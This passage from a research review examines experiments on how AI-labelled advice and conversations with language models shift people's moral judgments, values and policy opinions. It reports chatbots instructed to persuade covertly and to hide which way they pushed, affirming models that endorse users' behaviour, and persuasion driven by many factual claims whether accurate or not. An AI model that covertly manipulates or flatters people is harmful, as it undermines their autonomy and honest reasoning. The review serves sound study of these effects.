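|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | 1.75 (1.38–2.22) | 1.78 (1.40–2.27) |
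| Utilitarian | Deontological | 0.98 (0.80–1.21) | 1.09 (0.85–1.37) |
| Altruistic | Self-interested | 0.75 (0.59–0.91) | 0.61 (0.50–0.76) |
| Self-interested | Self-interested | 1.65 (1.36–2.13) | 1.46 (1.20–1.76) |

Dividing the ratios for opposite pieces of advice gives the total influence of each source. In the first study, this influence was about 1.8 for the AI and 1.6 for the human expert. In the second, it was about 2.2 for the AI and 2.4 for the human majority. The AI had slightly more influence in the first study and slightly less in the second, as one would expect if the label mattered little, though a modest difference could still exist in either study.

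Wolff's first study is a less direct test of moral advice than its size suggests. Two of the eight dilemmas in the main analysis had no moral content, such as a choice between a train and a bus. The advice was also much weaker than in the footbridge experiments. People followed it in about 55 percent of cases when it was credited to an AI and 54 percent when it was credited to a person, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Because the advice had so little effect, the label could not have reduced it by much.

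In the third study, 361 people read two recommendations for each of four dilemmas, one credited to an AI and one to a human whose photograph they saw. Wolff randomly varied which text carried which label. When both advisers agreed, their advice had a strong effect. In the two life-and-death dilemmas, the odds of a utilitarian choice were 8.4 times as high after utilitarian advice as after deontological advice (confidence interval 2.1 to 33.8). In the two everyday dilemmas, the odds of a self-interested choice were 5.7 times as high after self-interested advice as after altruistic advice (2.2 to 14.9).

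When the advisers disagreed, people followed the AI in 361 decisions and the human in 352. In another 38, they chose the midpoint of the scale. Excluding those, people followed the AI 50.6 percent of the time, with a rough confidence interval of 47 to 54 percent. That interval is slightly too narrow because many people made more than one decision. The result is still some of the best evidence for equal influence, because sellers who heard from both a person and a machine could compare them directly and could easily have sided with the person.

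The even split could hide preferences that cancel out. In the life-and-death dilemmas, the odds of following the AI were about half as high when the person in the photograph was the same sex as the participant (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.29 to 0.93). People were also less likely to follow the AI if they thought the human resembled them. Neither effect was clear in the everyday dilemmas. Wolff tested many such predictors, so one or two results could be due to chance, but Krügel and colleagues describe research in which people prefer advisers similar to themselves.

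In the fourth study, people made a decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. Wolff reports that opposing advice made them much less likely to keep their first decision, and that AI and human advice had similar effects. This is relevant to the seller, who may already have an opinion before asking anyone.

### Where a human source had the advantage

Wolff did find one difference in favour of humans. In everyday dilemmas involving strangers, people were more likely to follow altruistic advice from the human majority than from an AI (p = 0.006 for the difference between the two patterns). The prediction had been that human advice would have its advantage in dilemmas about friends and family instead.

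The result does not show that human advice had more influence, though. If people in the human group answered more generously whatever advice they received, they would follow altruistic advice more often and self-interested advice less often, which would produce the same statistical pattern. If human advice had more influence, people would follow it more often overall, but the rates were close, at 58 percent for the human majority and 56 percent for the AI. People can also learn from a survey majority what others consider normal, which they cannot learn from a single adviser.

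An experiment on conformity found a clearer human advantage. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley cases. One group answered without outside influence. Another joined a video call with six actors, who posed as fellow participants and unanimously gave answers that most people would reject. Two other groups heard the answers of what they believed was an autonomous AI but was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. The recordings gave either the answers alone or the answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

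People conformed more to the six humans than to the AI that gave answers without reasons, by 0.83 standard deviations. When the AI gave reasons, the difference shrank to 0.22 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Each group had only about 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in favor of the humans.

The experiment compared six live people with one synthetic voice, so the conditions differed in much more than the label. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the AI that did not. Venerina and colleagues do not say clearly which answers they used to measure conformity. But most of what people said in front of the human group was evidently compliance, in Kelman's sense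 of a change that lasts only while others are watching. One participant in an AI group asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

A machine may therefore put less social pressure on people than a human group does, but still change their private opinions at least as much. The argument about detachment concerns moral positions, so people's private answers matter more than their public ones.

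Giving reasons helped the AI in this experiment but made no clear difference in the studies by Krügel and Landes. The "seems good enough" rule offers a partial explanation. A robotic voice that gives an offensive answer without explanation may sound faulty, and several participants in that group said the AI seemed undertrained. But the rule doesn't explain why a bare recommendation from ChatGPT to push the stranger worked very well in the study by Krügel and colleagues. Their participants, however, read an answer to someone's question, while Venerina's heard an AI take its turn at the same task.

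### Why trust and influence come apart

People in these experiments repeatedly rated machines lower than one would expect from how much the machines influenced them. In the second footbridge experiment, they rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6 and the moral advisor's at 2.91. But people who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible than did people who followed the same advice from the moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 when the advice came with an argument).

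Krügel and colleagues think that people decided first and justified themselves afterwards. In their view, those who had followed ChatGPT could not easily appeal to its authority, so they convinced themselves that its advice made sense. A simpler explanation is that people may need more convincing to follow a source they think has little authority, so those who followed ChatGPT were the ones who found its advice especially plausible. Among all participants, including those who rejected the advice, the corresponding ratings were much closer, at 3.95 and 3.76.

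*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, by Tamura and colleagues, also found little connection between trust and influence. It did not include a human adviser for comparison, but it measured participants' general trust in AI. Those with more trust were no more likely to reverse their judgments after reading GPT-4o's counterarguments, generated in autumn 2024. Previous use of LLMs made no clear difference either. People were more likely to reverse their judgments if they had found the decision difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they had felt less confident about it.

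Age may matter too. In the switch dilemma, 39 percent of participants aged 65 to 83 reversed their judgment, compared with 23 percent of those aged 19 to 28. In the footbridge dilemma, the figures were 41 and 32 percent. Across both dilemmas, the age difference fell just short of statistical significance. Older participants who reversed their judgment in the footbridge dilemma tended to score lower on tests of cognitive ability. But only 12 percent of the older group had ever used an LLM, compared with 84 percent of the younger one, and everyone read the counterargument aloud in front of an experimenter. The setting may have made some participants more deferential, and some might have changed their answers without any counterargument.

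Krügel and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on trust. They suggest that people find dilemmas a burden and welcome any advice that relieves them of it. Tamura's finding about difficulty fits this idea, but two other results don't. Landes and colleagues found that absurd reasons made people less likely to follow the recommendation, so people don't accept just any advice. And in Wolff's first study, people followed advice about as often in trivial dilemmas as in life-and-death ones.

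The "seems good enough" rule explains more of the evidence. Someone who applies it accepts the advice on the screen unless something is obviously wrong with it, so general opinions about machines, or even memories of potted plants, have little effect. The seller might sincerely say that chatbots are unreliable on moral questions and still move towards whatever a chatbot recommends, as long as it sounds reasonable.

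People may not notice this influence. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, most participants said the AI had not affected their answers and rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change them. Surveys that ask people whether they would listen to a machine's moral advice could therefore greatly underestimate its influence.

### What the labels leave untested

Krügel, Landes and their colleagues measured authority, plausibility, trust and reliability, but none of them asked participants how much the adviser could feel. Wolff's first three studies measured participants' attitudes towards AI and, in the third, how similar and likeable the human adviser seemed. This is a serious omission because the argument depends on perceived experience.

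The experiments are still relevant, because the labels almost certainly changed perceived experience. In the surveys of Americans, people rated the emotional capacities of LLMs close to the bottom of the scale, and they would surely rate a named philosopher with a doctorate much higher. If perceived experience had a large effect on moral influence, replacing Frederick Shields with ChatGPT should usually have noticeably changed the advice's influence, unless something else about ChatGPT offset the effect.

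A machine's apparent lack of motives is the most obvious thing that could make up for its perceived lack of feeling, but it should give the machine little advantage over a philosopher with nothing to gain from the sale. A perceived lack of feeling therefore probably reduces an adviser's influence only slightly in everyday cases of this kind. The reduction could be larger in the footbridge case, where ChatGPT seems to have had about a sixth less influence than the moral advisor.

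All of this evidence concerns strangers. A philosopher, the majority in a survey and the person in a photograph can all feel, but none of them cares about the seller in particular. A close friend might know that the uncle has been saving for the laptop, and might think less of the seller for breaking the promise. In Haidt's social persuasion link, disapproval from people like this can change a judgment without any argument. A fair test would give the seller the same four sentences from a real friend or from a chatbot, perhaps by asking friends to pass on a prepared message. If the friend had more influence, researchers would still need to find out whether it came from the friend's capacity to feel or from the relationship.

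People may also interpret the labels differently now. In May 2023, ChatGPT was about six months old, and many participants probably knew little about it. Newer models, such as GPT-4o from 2024, might write more persuasive advice, but that alone would not favour either label if both carried the same text. A change in people's beliefs about machines could favour one. If people now see LLMs as more competent, the machine label might increase the advice's influence, and if they have become more suspicious of the companies behind LLMs, the label might reduce it.

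## What extended conversations with language models do to moral judgments

In most of the experiments with source labels, participants read a few sentences of advice and could not reply. A laptop seller who talks to a real chatbot can object that the uncle could easily afford another laptop, and the chatbot can answer. Several research teams have measured people's moral views before and after such conversations, or compared the views of people who had different conversations. Their results are the best test of the argument's conclusion on its strongest reading, that LLMs hardly change moral views at all.

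### Separating two moral inclinations

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) used process dissociation, a method from memory research, to separate concern for the five people on the track from indifference to the man on the bridge. The method gives each person one score for deontological inclination, which is the tendency to reject harmful acts whatever their results, and another for utilitarian inclination, which is the tendency to favour the best overall outcome.

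The method uses matched pairs of dilemmas. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a pair in which a driver is about to hit a mother and her child. In the incongruent version, the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. An aversion to causing harm counts against swerving, but the overall outcome favours it. In the congruent version, a group of children replaces the old woman. Swerving would now do more harm than good, so the aversion to causing harm and the overall outcome both count against it.

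Suppose that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm leads the person to reject the act with probability D, and otherwise the person accepts it. In a congruent dilemma, either inclination can produce a rejection. In an incongruent one, only the aversion can, and only when outcomes have not already settled the answer. This gives two equations:

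P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U leaves D:

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 5 of 10 incongruent ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If a conversation then reduces the incongruent rejections to 3, U rises to 0.6 and D falls to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Changing only the incongruent answers therefore changes both scores, though in this example U changes much more than D.

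The method can't measure aversion to harm in anyone who rejects every congruent act and accepts every incongruent one, because all of that person's answers follow the outcomes. Their U is 1, so D is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Lyu and colleagues therefore excluded one participant from their first study and four from their second. If those people had talked to the model that argued from consequences, excluding them would slightly understate its effect.

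U seems to measure concern for outcomes fairly well. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered U but not D, while a procedure meant to increase empathy raised D but not U. According to Ludwig and colleagues, D is harder to interpret because it seems to reflect an emotional aversion to harmful acts but can also reflect deliberate thought about moral rules. A rise in D after a conversation with an LLM could therefore mean that the conversation strengthened the aversion to harmful acts or drew attention to a moral rule.

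### Arguing from rules or from consequences

Lyu and colleagues built two versions of GPT-4o, one that gave arguments based on moral rules and one that gave arguments based on consequences. In the first study, the 124 participants judged the 20 dilemmas alone, judged each one again after talking it through in a discussion session, and judged them alone once more two weeks later. The participants had 6,106 exchanges in total, about 49 per person, so a typical discussion of one dilemma lasted only two or three exchanges.

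The published averages include negative values of D, which the raw formula cannot produce. The averages appear to be given in standard deviations from the mean of the whole study.

| Model | Inclination | Before | During the discussion session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
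| Consequence-based | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The two groups began with almost identical scores. In the discussion session, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These large effects are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs have almost no influence on moral judgment.

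Each model raised the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. The formulas imply that people changed their answers to both kinds of dilemma. For example, participants in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* had typical raw scores, with an average U of 0.19 and an average D of 0.47. Someone with those scores would reject harm in about 57 percent of congruent dilemmas and 38 percent of incongruent ones. For U to reach 0.40 with D unchanged, those rates would have to become 68 and 28 percent. For D to reach 0.70 with U unchanged, they would have to become 76 and 57 percent.

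Either way, participants rejected more harm in congruent dilemmas. That makes sense, because both versions of GPT-4o had reason to advise against harm that did no overall good. But it means that part of the measured change came from participants rejecting acts that both moral outlooks condemn, rather than from switching outlooks.

The consequence-based model raised utilitarian inclination by 0.84, and the rule-based model raised deontological inclination by 0.83. These similar effects seem to count against the idea that arguments cannot overcome emotional resistance. If people refuse to harm someone because the thought upsets them, and reasons rarely change such reactions, the consequence-based model should have been less persuasive. It did not lower deontological inclination, so people may have felt as much aversion as before but given more weight to the lives at stake. Haidt could reply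 that the model's arguments worked by triggering a second intuition, about the people who would otherwise die.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants internalized the arguments and that utilitarian changes last longer than deontological ones. Their evidence for the difference in duration is that only the deontological score fell significantly between the last two sessions. But the two scores fell by 0.23 and 0.16, which are too similar to show that one kind of change lasts longer.

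The final session used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants' memory of them makes the claim about internalization less certain. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this problem, but the persuasion research they cite is about fiction and advertising. Participants who remembered an argument and still found it convincing would have internalized it, but those who repeated an old answer to be consistent would not. New dilemmas in the final session would have helped distinguish these cases.

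### From dilemmas to policies

The second study by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 people in the United States, added a group that judged the dilemmas without an LLM. Compared with this group, people who talked to the consequence-based model had a stronger utilitarian inclination, by 0.67 standard deviations, and a similar deontological inclination. The rule-based model raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian inclination by 0.75, which it had not clearly done in the first study. The second study therefore replicated the broad effect, but not the finding that the rule-based model changes only one inclination.

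The comparison group had no conversation, so the study cannot show how much people would have changed after discussing the dilemmas with a neutral partner. But discussion alone cannot explain why the two LLM groups moved in opposite directions. Average utilitarian inclination was −0.59 after the rule-based conversations, 0.62 after the consequence-based ones and 0.01 without a conversation.

Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The LLMs had not discussed any of these policies. Lyu and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much each model had affected these ratings by changing people's moral inclinations.

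The rule-based model had a significant negative indirect effect, through deontological inclination, on agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and on voting intentions for all 11. This effect lowered agreement by 0.52 points for abortion rights, 0.44 for mandatory vaccination and 0.22 for quarantine. The consequence-based model had no significant indirect effect on any policy through utilitarian inclination.

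Lyu and colleagues had predicted this. People who care most about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be, so becoming more utilitarian need not shift their views in the same direction. People worried about doing wrong may prefer to leave things as they are, and every policy in the study was a change. Alternatively, the conversations may have made people more reluctant to act. Tamura and colleagues point to research suggesting that answers to moral dilemmas partly reflect a general preference for doing nothing. If the rule-based model strengthened this preference, that could explain why people became less supportive of policies as different as torture and vaccination.

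However, an indirect effect is weaker evidence than a difference in opinion between the groups. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned the models, so the models caused the rise in deontological inclination, but the link between that inclination and policy views is only a correlation. Conway and Gawronski found that more religious people tend to have stronger deontological inclinations, and religious people may oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to how they answer dilemmas. An indirect effect could therefore appear even if the conversations didn't change anyone's view of abortion.

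### Ratings pushed up and down

Yue Teng and colleagues tried to change opinions about more ordinary misconduct. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, and in another, a man loudly tells his wife her cooking tastes awful. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. They spoke in Chinese and read the chatbot's replies on a screen. The experimenter could not understand Chinese, which gave participants less reason to worry about being judged.

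For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, it argued for leniency by raising points such as the pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of repairing the damage. If the rating was below 5, it emphasised the harms and the alternatives the wrongdoer had neglected. If the rating was 5, it chose a direction at random. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach" and barred it from revealing which way it was pushing. For the other four acts, the chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated all eight acts again about two weeks later.

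| Conversation | People analysed | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The raw averages are a better guide than the paper's effect sizes, which are not fully consistent. For example, the largest is 2.069 standard deviations in the abstract but 2.269 in the results section. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but neither the stricter nor the more lenient ratings changed significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

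A bigger difficulty is that the chatbot pushed every rating other than 5 towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion, a pattern called regression to the mean. A person who usually rates favouritism a 6 may rate it 8 on one occasion, and the next rating will probably be lower.

To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the acts in the neutral condition by whether participants had first rated them above or below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the session, while the ratings the chatbot tried to change did. This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect.

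To test whether the persuasion lasted, Teng and colleagues compared the ratings made right after the conversations with those made two weeks later. High ratings in the neutral condition fell, as regression to the mean predicts, while ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. They infer that the persuasion lasted. But a test of lasting persuasion should compare the first rating with the last one. The high ratings in the neutral condition also ended up lower, so some of the 0.67-point fall in the lenient condition might have happened without the chatbot.

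The experiment also does not show that the direction of the chatbot's arguments mattered. A chatbot that fairly presented both sides might also have moved extreme ratings towards the middle. Researchers could rule this out by choosing the direction at random for every rating, so that the chatbot would sometimes urge someone who already considered an act very wrong to judge it even more harshly. Lyu and colleagues did assign opposite arguments at random, so their study is stronger evidence of persuasion.

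The conversations had less effect on how severely people thought the wrongdoers should be punished. There was a small overall effect right after the conversations, but it was no longer detectable two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings did not change significantly at any point. So someone who came to see the manager's favouritism as less immoral did not necessarily want a lighter punishment.

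Participants rated the persuasive and neutral conversations as about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but people can notice such an attempt and still like the persuader. Asking participants directly what the chatbot was trying to do would have been more informative.

They also suggest that AI's influence may last longer than people's, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions disappeared within about three days. That comparison is weak because learning what a group thinks is different from spending five minutes discussing reasons, and a person who discussed the same reasons might have had an equally lasting effect.

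### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

Lyu, Teng and their colleagues instructed their models to argue for particular views, but most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice use one without such instructions. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied a situation closer to this with 200 American adults. Participants read real dilemmas from people seeking advice and wrote the advice they would give. Before writing their advice on the second of three dilemmas, some talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. A comparison group instead read a fixed set of AI-written considerations.

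Participants completed a values questionnaire after each dilemma. Those who had talked to an LLM gave more priority to values concerned with personal interests, relative to values concerned with other people, than the comparison group did. The differences ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and came mainly from greater weight on self-enhancement, which includes personal advancement. The effect had shrunk to nearly zero by the next dilemma, which participants handled without an LLM.

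The study suggests that an apparently balanced chatbot can affect which considerations seem important when people make a decision. A seller who had just discussed the laptop might give a little more weight to the extra $100, even if the chatbot had avoided taking sides. The study does not show that participants changed their moral verdicts, because values are more general than judgments about particular acts. Participants' opinions of the LLMs did not predict how far their values shifted, which fits the weak connection between trust and influence in the label experiments.

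A short-lived effect can still matter if the person acts on it at once. The seller may accept the online offer that evening, then think about the uncle again and be unable to get the laptop back.

Ordinary chatbots can also take sides without anyone telling them to. The affirming model that Cheng and colleagues used in live conversations had special instructions, but the researchers checked that it endorsed people's behaviour about as often as leading commercial models did. Eight rounds of conversation with it left people surer that they had been right. The researchers had asked for conflicts that were ambiguous and fairly minor, and people might be harder to influence about a serious dispute when they were already certain they were right.

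### Contested policies and expert human persuaders

Studies of political persuasion are much larger and sometimes include human persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the United Kingdom rated political statements before and after a conversation with an LLM that argued for one side. With GPT-4o, a conversation changed opinions 41 percent more than a single written message did, and with GPT-4.5 it changed them 52 percent more. If the same is true of moral questions, experiments that only show people a passage underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be. Tamura and colleagues, for instance, played participants a recording of ChatGPT's text appearing on a screen, so they could not question the argument.

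In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people who had strong reasons to succeed. Most of their 6,923 participants discussed disputed British policies by text with an AI or a person, and rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

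The AI models changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters, 5.9 points more than the fundraisers and 8.2 points more than the members of the public. Among people who had opposed the policy stance they discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They wrote about 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the experiments, conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

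In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI's advantage over them was 6 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is not a controlled test of emotion against reason. Still, it is some evidence against the view that people need an emotional connection to change their minds.

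A final experiment measured charitable giving, which has a clearer moral side than some policy opinions do. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. The fundraisers came from a company that had spent years raising money for the same charity. Participants also rated the AI more empathetic than the fundraisers.

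Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again several months later. The table compares their result with those of the other studies with a usable estimate of how much of a change remained.

| What the conversation changed | Time until follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Value priorities, without a persuasive goal | Next task | None detectable |
| Deontological inclination, on the same dilemmas | Two weeks | 72% |
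| Utilitarian inclination, on the same dilemmas | Two weeks | 81% |
| Political opinions, with GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Policy opinions, with several AI models | 5–10 months | 14% |

These studies used different topics, models and questions, so the figures do not show how a single effect declines over time. Still, they make it risky to assume that a moral change present after two weeks will last for a year. In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still statistically detectable, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

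Conversations with LLMs can therefore be more persuasive than conversations with skilled people, at least on policy questions and small donations. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, or ask which they thought it was, so some may have assumed they were talking to a person who could feel. The studies by Lyu and Teng are limited because they included no human persuader and did not vary how much feeling participants saw in the model.

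When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it became 4.2 points less persuasive. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of seeming human on persuasion. Any benefit from seeming more human was too small to make up for the lost information.
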